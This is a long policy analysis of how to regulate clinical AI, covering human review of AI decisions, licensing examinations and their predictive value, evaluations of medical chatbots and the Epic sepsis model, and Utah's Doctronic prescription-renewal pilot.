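
The same reviewer can improve a mediocre system and make a very good one worse, because a very good system leaves her few errors to correct and many correct decisions that she might wrongly change. But the formula gives every error the same weight. In the middle row she corrects 50 errors and adds 99. If the 50 were missed drug interactions and the 99 were needless phone calls to patients, most people would want to keep her.

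Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the studies it draws on. In one, doctors judged a Google system better than physicians across 159 simulated consultations. The system took a good medical history in 85% of them, against 50% for the physicians. In another, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as doctors did, though the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The evidence closest to practice is a randomised trial from 2023, in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care.

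Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations rather than real consultations, and that a few recent studies still found doctors matching or beating AI, including on cases with unusual features. The cardiologist Eric Topol objects in Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that the claim "remains unproven" for this reason. Two of the co-authors, Neal and Vinod Khosla, also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI.

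None of those comparisons shows that a reviewer makes a good system worse. The article bases that claim largely on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It compares people working with AI to whichever of the two did better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better alone, the combination outperformed the person by 0.46.

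In one set of experiments, people advised by an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, which is plausible, though their analysis doesn't establish it.

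The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), used AI agents to find and read 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few studies tested the AI by itself.

These results count specifically against having a person see the AI's output and then make the final decision, as happened in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. The update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although it can't show that the division of labour was the cause. A clinic could, for example, let the system decide routine renewals and send low-confidence cases to a doctor, which would keep humans involved without having them check every decision.

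### Reviewers who defer and reviewers who don't

A reviewer can also fail by agreeing with everything. In the formula, *c* and *w* are then both 0, so the error rate doesn't change, and the doctor only signs the decision the system already made for the patient.

Vaccaro and colleagues cite research in which people treated an AI's suggestion as a strong guide and stopped looking for other information. A doctor may also have practical reasons to defer to an AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the tool turns out to be right, so she might order the biopsy even if she is confident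 in her own judgment.

But reviewers don't always defer to AI. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of them by one common measure. Its advice did not improve their readings on average, because they gave it too little weight. The *JAMA* paper also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject found this aversion, and that it is strongest among experts.

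Reviewers who distrust a good system lower its accuracy, while reviewers who defer to it do not change its accuracy but defeat the purpose of having someone who considers the case and answers for it. A regulator who requires human review should therefore test the reviewers too, for example by mixing known errors and known right answers into their work to estimate *c* and *w*. The regulator would need to repeat the estimates, since doctors who rely on AI may lose skill. A *JAMA* article cites evidence that this has already happened to doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

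### Could a firm answer for the system instead?

Defenders of task testing can reply that a legislature could hold the firm or hospital liable for what the system does and give people a right of appeal, and that the regulator could then judge the system by its results.

This reply is mostly convincing about answerability. The Dutch tax authority had to answer for its scoring system even though it tried to blame the model. A firm usually has more money than a doctor and, unlike her, can fix the system. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who can't reliably catch the errors. If they are right, requiring a human signature gives the patient someone to blame without giving anyone a good reason to improve the system.

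Firm liability would need changes before it could serve this purpose. Current liability rules assume a supervising human, as epocrates notes in its summary of the *JAMA* article. A start-up may also have no money left by the time its patients sue, so regulators would have to require insurance. And if a fault costs a firm $2 million a year in damages but would cost $5 million a year to prevent, a firm that faces only financial penalties will probably leave it alone. Lovén mentions a possible professional credential whose holders would be strictly liable (liable even without being at fault) for the AI outputs they sign. That would give a named person a strong reason to insist on fixing the fault, without requiring them to decide every case again.

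A right of appeal answers part of the argument from reasons. If 3% of 10,000 housing applicants appeal, officers have 300 cases to hear and can give each far more time than if they decided all 10,000. They would have to decide these cases from scratch, because an officer who asks only whether the system's answer was defensible will tend to defer to it. But appeals come too late for some decisions. A family refused emergency housing needs somewhere to sleep that night, so a human should review that refusal before it takes effect.

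Appeals are much less useful for prescriptions, because they mainly catch wrongful refusals. If the system renews a dangerous prescription, the patient has got what she asked for and has no reason to complain until it harms her. Her protection has to come from testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. The arguments for having a human decide every routine renewal are therefore weak, provided that the system is good enough and a solvent firm takes responsibility for it.

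That reply fails for judges, because a company could insure a sentencing program for any sum and the program would still have no authority to imprison anyone. Having a judge sign whatever the program drafts doesn't solve the problem either, since the public gave her the power to decide cases and she would no longer be deciding them. If courts want to use such programs, they could have judges record a provisional sentence and their reasons before seeing the program's recommendation.

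## Do licensing examinations predict performance in practice?

Judges and doctors have to pass examinations before they get power over other people's lives. If those examinations predict good work, regulators have some reason to give AI systems similar ones.

But an examination is only one part of a professional licence. An American doctor also needs a medical degree and a period of practice under supervision, and the licensing board looks into her character, including any criminal record. Her licence is valid only for certain tasks, patients or conditions, which are called her scope of practice. She has to renew the licence, the board can suspend it, and her patients can sue her. These parts make up for gaps in one another. An examination can't reveal that a surgeon drinks before operating, but her colleagues may notice and complain to the board.

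### Proposals to license clinical AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, propose adapting the whole package to AI systems that treat patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, but most of them do one narrow job. A language model can do many jobs, and one company may build it while another adapts it and a third extends it. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, shows how the proposal matches each part of a clinician's licence to something for AI:

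| Clinician | AI system |
|---|---|
| Degree and national examinations | Tests of each competence, defined in advance |
| Supervised training | Supervised pilot at an accredited centre |
| Scope of practice | List of approved functions and patients, with a degree of autonomy for each |
| Permission from each hospital | Approval by the hospital's AI committee, which can switch the system off |
| Continuing education | Yearly rerun of updated tests, plus reports on clinical results |
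| Discipline and liability | A board that can order changes or revoke the licence; developers liable for the more autonomous functions |

Nothing in the right-hand column corresponds to the character check.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a way to license clinical AI systems in *JAMA* in April 2026. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, a system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialist examinations. It would then work in a clinic while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough over a set number of patients, it would get a licence for that setting and for certain tasks, such as taking histories and recommending next steps. The licence would last one or two years and would not allow the system to prescribe alone.

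Requiring AI systems to score at least the median would hold them to a higher standard than people, since half the candidates score below it and most of those still pass. But it probably wouldn't exclude many systems, because leading models have scored well above the pass mark on USMLE-style questions since 2023. A regulator would also need the examination's owners to supply Step 1 scores, because candidates have received only a pass or fail since 2022.

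Two organisations have written bills for state legislatures to copy. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and businesses, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, has largely the same text. Both would license the company that runs a system, not the model. Under the ALEC draft, a new company normally gets a provisional licence for at least two years. It then gets a full licence if a state official decides that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human professional in the same field. The official chooses the tests, and the draft names no examination. The company must also carry malpractice insurance and appoint a doctor as medical director, and its main owners must pass criminal background checks.

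Some of the other provisions favour companies at patients' expense. If the official hasn't decided within 90 days of receiving a complete application, or 120 if it needs an ethics review, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days just by swearing that it meets the requirements. An understaffed office could therefore let an untested system treat patients for three months. The official may cap the number of patients during this period, but the cap doesn't apply to people whose doctors attest that they are terminally ill or have several chronic conditions. These patients are among the hardest to treat, and a trial on healthier people would reveal little about how the system handles them. The Cicero bill also presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk. This resembles the presumption that patients have capacity, but that presumption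 is justified by a patient's right to run her own life, which doesn't apply to an AI service.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill introduced in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off. It would require FDA clearance and a state's permission, but no examination or supervised period. Utah already lets AI prescribe some drugs in state-approved pilots. Of these proposals, only the one by Bergman and his co-authors specifies an examination and a pass mark, so it depends most on whether USMLE scores predict good care.

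### Doctors' scores and their patients

*Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) examined the records of 150,907 patients whom 1,744 doctors treated in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. When a doctor's average score across the exam's three steps was one standard deviation higher, the patient's odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower (plausibly between 1% and 11%). About 27 in every 1,000 patients died, so a 6% reduction means roughly 25 deaths per 1,000 instead of 27.

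A difference of two lives per thousand patients is worthwhile, but it is too small to make the score a good guide to any one doctor. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in patients' risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a larger gap than the one associated with a standard deviation in examination score. The researchers worked with the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the USMLE and has an interest in a positive result. They controlled for how ill the patients were but had no data on staffing levels or nurses' qualifications, and high scorers may get jobs in better-equipped hospitals.

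The study probably understates how useful the examination is. People who never passed all three steps weren't treating patients, so Abulela and colleagues could compare only the scores of doctors who had passed. An examination might be most useful for excluding the people who fail it, and such a study can't observe how they would have practiced.

British evidence suggests a stronger link with serious misconduct and incompetence. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) matched marks in the examinations for family doctors and hospital physicians with sanctions by the General Medical Council, the national regulator. The sanctions ranged from a warning to removal from the register. Doctors at the 2.5th percentile of marks were about 12 times as likely to have a sanction as doctors at the 97.5th.

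The two results differ less than they appear to, because the British one compares extremes and the American one compares doctors a single standard deviation apart. If marks follow a bell curve, the British extremes are 3.92 standard deviations apart. A twelvefold difference over that distance means that each standard deviation drop in marks multiplies the odds of a sanction by about 1.9, since 1.9^3.92 is roughly 12. Over the same distance, the American result implies odds of death about 1.27 times as high for the lowest scorers as for the highest. Marks therefore seem to predict sanctions much better than deaths. This makes sense, since a patient's death depends on her illness and on a hospital team, while a sanction concerns one doctor. Only about 1.6% of doctors on the register received a sanction during the study, so most low scorers did not receive one in that time.

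Wakeford and colleagues also found that clinical examinations predicted sanctions better than multiple-choice papers did. In the clinical examination for family doctors, candidates hold 13 simulated consultations with actors playing patients. The USMLE also had a clinical examination from 2004, but its owners abandoned it in 2021. The plan to give AI systems the USMLE therefore leaves out the kind of test that better predicted sanctions in Britain, although clinicians might notice poor consultations in the supervised period that follows.

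Evidence is less consistent on whether scores predict how young doctors do in training. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* cites a review that found minimal correlation between scores on the first two steps of the examination and other measures, such as supervisors' ratings. It also notes that the examination was never meant to predict success in hospital training.

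### Weaker evidence from bar examinations

The bar examination, which lawyers must pass in most American states, has less evidence behind it. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, studied about 105,000 California lawyers. They estimate that a lawyer who scored 1440, then the state's pass mark, has an 8.8% chance of facing discipline within 35 years, compared with 19% for a lawyer who scored 1330.

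However, Anderson and Muller had no individual scores. They estimated each lawyer's score from the usual entrance-test results at her law school, so in effect they were comparing law schools. Graduates of less selective schools may get into trouble more often for other reasons, such as more of them working alone with nobody to catch a missed deadline. Anderson and Muller don't claim that low scores cause misconduct. They also used the month when each lawyer joined the bar to separate likely first-time passers from likely repeaters, which required no estimated scores. About 3.8% of first-time passers faced discipline within 35 years, compared with more than 12% of people who had failed before.

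Comparisons between states suggest otherwise. *Examining the California Cut Score* used disciplinary statistics from 48 jurisdictions and found that a high pass mark didn't protect the public better. This is weak evidence too, since a state that investigates complaints thoroughly will record more discipline than a lax one with equally good lawyers.

Discipline is also a crude measure, because a lawyer can write muddled contracts for years without breaking a rule. A Nevada study instead asked supervisors, colleagues and judges to rate lawyers with one to five years' experience on skills such as analysis and clear writing. About 37% of the 1,414 eligible lawyers took part. *Bar Exam News* (2023), written for Nevada Lawyer by two people who worked on the study, reports that multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. Only the judges' ratings correlated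 even modestly with scores on the written papers. As with the doctors, everyone in the study had passed the exam, so it can't show how people who failed would have performed.

Some states are now looking for alternatives to the bar examination. Washington is preparing to admit some lawyers on the basis of a portfolio of their work. Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) objects that the examination rewards speed and memorisation, and *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* (2024) makes an empirical case for supervised practice.

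### Chatbots that know the answer

The gap between test scores and results in use can be much wider for AI systems. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

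When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Much of the knowledge didn't reach the users. They left out important symptoms and often failed to pick the right suggestion from the several a model offered. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed on the brain, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither examination-style questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures. The models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at questioning users. But a newer model's higher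 examination score isn't evidence of this, since the examination supplies all the facts.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of a more recent product, ChatGPT Health, which recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. The test used written cases, so it doesn't show what patients would have done. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some measured failures result from how the question is put. If so, the product may be safer than those figures suggest, but regulators should be equally suspicious of a high score from a single format.

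A larger trial had better results, though on more subjective measures. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered three chatbots to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app: two designed to help people prepare for a medical appointment, and a control with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated conversations with the specialised chatbots as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and all three chatbots as about equally safe. People who used the specialised chatbots were also more likely to feel prepared. The trial didn't measure whether anyone's appointment went better, which matters because good answers did not always lead to good decisions among Bean's participants.

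Clinicians, too, can fail to use a model's knowledge, or can adopt its mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a system that commented on clinicians' notes in 16 Kenyan clinics. Doctors who reviewed 1,469 records found that its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of them, which would be an excellent examination mark, but they also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In another 118 records, the system led clinicians to remove a risk in their first draft, so it may well have done more good than harm.

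*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of AI help for clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but aren't doctors. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers in 16 Kenyan facilities. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI help, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers found no sign that the system was unsafe. It may have had a modest benefit, but a regulator couldn't have predicted the size of that benefit from the model's medical knowledge.

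### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also do well in its developer's hospitals and badly elsewhere. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is a statistical formula, much simpler than a language model, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

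Researchers judge models that predict sepsis by a statistic called the AUROC. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one group of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

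Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons, including that the model used antibiotic prescriptions to make its predictions. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so its predictions partly repeated the doctor's own judgement, which made the correct ones less useful.

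Not all of Epic's models disappointed. Patel and colleagues found that one for predicting when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79 outside the company's own sites, almost the same as the 0.80 Epic had reported. Epic also replaced the sepsis model in 2022 with a version that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits:

| Hospital system | AUROC | Alarm setting that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
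|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the independent results were about as good as Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. But a single national score would still be a poor guide for a hospital. If Michigan copied Emory's alarm setting of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Although MetroHealth had the best AUROC, its alarms were wrong more often than Oregon's, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count, when the model has no usable score. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital.

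Bergman concludes that every hospital should test a system on its own patients, whatever the seller reports. Licensing boards don't usually require such local testing of doctors. A doctor who moves from Michigan to Georgia may need a new state licence, but nobody expects the move to make her much worse at recognising sepsis.

### Why people's scores support more inferences

Examiners can rely on only a few hundred questions to test a doctor because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can work out the right dose from a written case can nearly always also read a label and notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. No examination checks these basic abilities, since a doctor's schooling and ordinary life already provide evidence of them. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that examination performance is also linked to conduct, perhaps because studying medicine well and behaving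 well as a doctor draw on some of the same psychological processes.

If two abilities have a correlation of *r*, people who are *z* standard deviations above average on one will, on average, be *rz* standard deviations above average on the other. Anderson and Muller cite a correlation of 0.57 between the American law school entrance test and the multiple-choice part of the bar examination. Someone two standard deviations above average on the entrance test should be about 1.14 standard deviations above average on that part of the bar examination. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, that person has about an 8% chance of scoring below average, compared with 50% if the tests were unrelated.

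That calculation holds for people like those who supplied the data. For an AI system, nobody knows which correlations apply. *PSEBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on sorting patient safety incident reports according to a written policy, including some reports that lacked information the model needed. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 gave the right verdict roughly 75% to 90% of the time, but scores for noticing missing information fell as low as 36.5%. Models with specialist medical training were also poorly suited to the task. A nurse who sorted complete reports that well would probably notice when a report didn't name the drug.

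AI models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, which could be seen as the same pattern found in people. But most benchmarks resemble one another, with a complete question and an answer that a computer can mark, so the correlation shows little about conversations with confused patients. Examiners also tend to leave out the easy tasks on which Kelly and colleagues found models weak. Each new model may come from a different training method, so correlations among last year's models may not hold for it.

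Regulators can test an AI model on far more cases than a person. Examiners can test a candidate for a medical licence for only a few days, and have to infer how the candidate would handle everything else. They can give a model 30,000 cases over a weekend, including easy cases, incomplete cases and conversations with actors. Testing the job directly requires fewer inferences from one ability to another, which is a good reason not to build an AI licence around an examination designed for people.

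### A study that would settle it

Each trial so far has tested only one system or a few, so the trials can't show whether systems with higher examination scores do better with patients. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to perhaps 20 systems with widely varying scores. If the true correlation between scores and results were 0.6, a study of 20 systems would have about an 80% chance of detecting it.

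A large public hospital in Sichuan, China, has already used a suitable design on a smaller scale. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes how the hospital randomised access to a chatbot when patients booked appointments online. Patients could describe their symptoms to it before the visit, and the researchers linked their use of it to hospital records. In a larger version, each patient would get one of the 20 systems or none. After using it, she would say what she thought was wrong and how urgently she needed care. Her doctor, without knowing which system she had used, would then record the correct diagnosis and urgency. Every patient would still have her appointment, which limits the harm a bad system could do, though staff would have to call anyone who cancelled. Emergencies such as heart attacks would need a separate trial, perhaps on a telephone advice line, because those patients don't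 book appointments.

The choice of outcome determines how large, and therefore how expensive, such a study would be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%, researchers would need about 10,800 patients for each system, or 216,000 in all. Testing whether patients judge urgency correctly would take far fewer. If about 40% judged it correctly without help, as in Bean's study, detecting a rise to 50% would take about 390 patients per group, or about 8,200 in all, fewer than took part in the Kenyan trial.

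Before the trial, the researchers would also test every system on the USMLE, consultations with actors, and cases with missing facts, and would publish the scores. If the USMLE predicted patients' outcomes about as well as the other tests did, the *JAMA* proposal would have the evidence it now lacks. If the consultations with actors predicted them much better, regulators should use those instead. Developers would probably have replaced most of the 20 systems by the time the results came out, but the finding would still be useful because it would be about the tests. Researchers would have to check it again whenever developers changed how they train their models.

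## How much does supervised practice show? Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Without waiting for such a study, Utah has let a system from the company Doctronic handle residents' requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. A doctor checked every renewal at first, but the plan is to stop most of these checks if the system does well. The licensing proposal by Bressman and colleagues also includes a supervised period, so Utah is an early test of how much such a period can show.

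The pilot needs special permission because the law reserves renewals for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The Office can't suspend federal law, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, so in practice Utah decides.

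### The Doctronic agreement

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids. The roughly 190 drugs it may renew range from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners.

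A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the label or pill bottle. The system checks this against Surescripts, an electronic record of patients' prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent lab tests. It must pass the case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

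Under the original terms, a doctor had to approve the renewals of the first 250 patients before they reached a pharmacy, and review those of the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first step. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the Office has to approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the original terms, the first 250 patients might have asked mostly for statins and allergy tablets, and the system could then have renewed blood thinners without a prior check after handling only a few.

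The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no pass marks, and the Office's list of later changes doesn't include any. Legion Health's later pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions has stricter terms. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate at which doctors agree with Legion's system must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000.

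Utah had little evidence about renewals when it approved Doctronic. The company's proposal cited a study of 500 online urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Treating a new complaint is a different job from deciding whether a drug taken for years is still suitable. Doctronic's two chief executives co-wrote the study. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that an analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* also criticised the limited evidence before launch.

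### The first five months

Utah published the first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed the queried cases, and at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate for 97% of all renewal recommendations. The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought this was right in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%.

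For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| System's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Right | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Too cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals matter most for safety because, without prior review, they would have gone to a pharmacy even though neither doctor was satisfied. They weren't necessarily dangerous. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the disagreements up to then as no more than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the Office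 thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary patients.

The 97% figure makes the system look better than it should, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had queried. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctors approved, and had queried, say, 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the system's recommendations. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, puts the 91% in fairer context by reporting that the doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other.

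These figures' precision is hard to judge because Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small but gives no number. If doctors agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 95%. With 910 out of 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the Office has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the Office.

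By the standards Utah set for Legion, Doctronic's results so far would fail. Even the flattering figure of 97% is below 98%.

### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, wrote to the Office recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The Board had learnt of the pilot only after the system was live. It argued that somebody has to check at each renewal for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works, so renewal isn't a clerical task. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

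The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) noted that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter. It said that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It also invited the Board to look at the data and comment on future proposals. The Board and the Office have since set up a joint working group.

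The state had the better argument about suspension, because a doctor still had to approve every renewal. But it didn't really answer the Board's point about what a renewal is for. If a renewal is a chance to notice that a patient has changed, a doctor who reads only what the system has collected may miss the change too.

About two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted much of this in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has been getting. Her full health record might also show that her kidneys are failing, her blood pressure has dropped too low, or another doctor has diagnosed bipolar disorder, which matters if she takes certain antidepressants. The Office points out that ordinary renewals often happen without this information too. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills based on dispensing history, and busy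 clinics approve requests from a queue with little individual review.

Comparing the system with what it would replace is the right approach, but an emergency refill only supplies a patient until she can reach her doctor, while a Doctronic renewal can postpone the visit. The Office acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any refuse. It decided not to require this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider.

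The memorandum also shows problems with the drug list. It describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, then proposes laboratory tests for patients on blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure. It recommends removing flecainide, one of the heart-rhythm drugs that increased deaths in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before launch and left flecainide on it. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns in public, the Office removed flecainide and butalbital, a habit-forming ingredient in a headache remedy.

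It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake. Doctronic declared in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and exempting the pilot from the cap. It now requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves, though self-insurance is worth little if the company runs out of money. Every renewal carries a doctor's name, which the Office presents as a guarantee of accountability. But in the original agreement the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients she had no contact with. Patients can still sue, but those renewals pose little threat to her licence, and that threat is part of what makes a doctor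 answerable.

### Why agreement isn't the same as a good outcome

The doctors in the pilot judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the system had gathered. Suppose a patient doesn't know that her kidneys are failing. The system doesn't find out, the doctor sees nothing wrong, and both approve the renewal. This counts as agreement, and it would also count as agreement between two doctors who read the same file, so the comparison in the state's slides can't show what the file leaves out. In some cases the doctor did notice a gap and ask for laboratory results, and those cases are among the 9% that counted against the system.

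Agreement also rises when reviewers stop paying attention. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, raised this danger in a letter to the Board in June. It argued that agreement rates on their own don't establish that a system is safe to work without review. Arithmetic supports this. Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of right recommendations that they query needlessly. Then

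agreement = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*w*.

If reviewers never query a correct recommendation, a 98% agreement rate could mean that the system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch only a fifth of its errors. Distinguishing these cases requires a separate measurement of the share of errors reviewers catch. Having doctors decide before they see the system's recommendation would also help.

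A low agreement rate can mislead too. If the system spotted interactions better than the doctors did, each one it caught and they missed would count as excessive caution.

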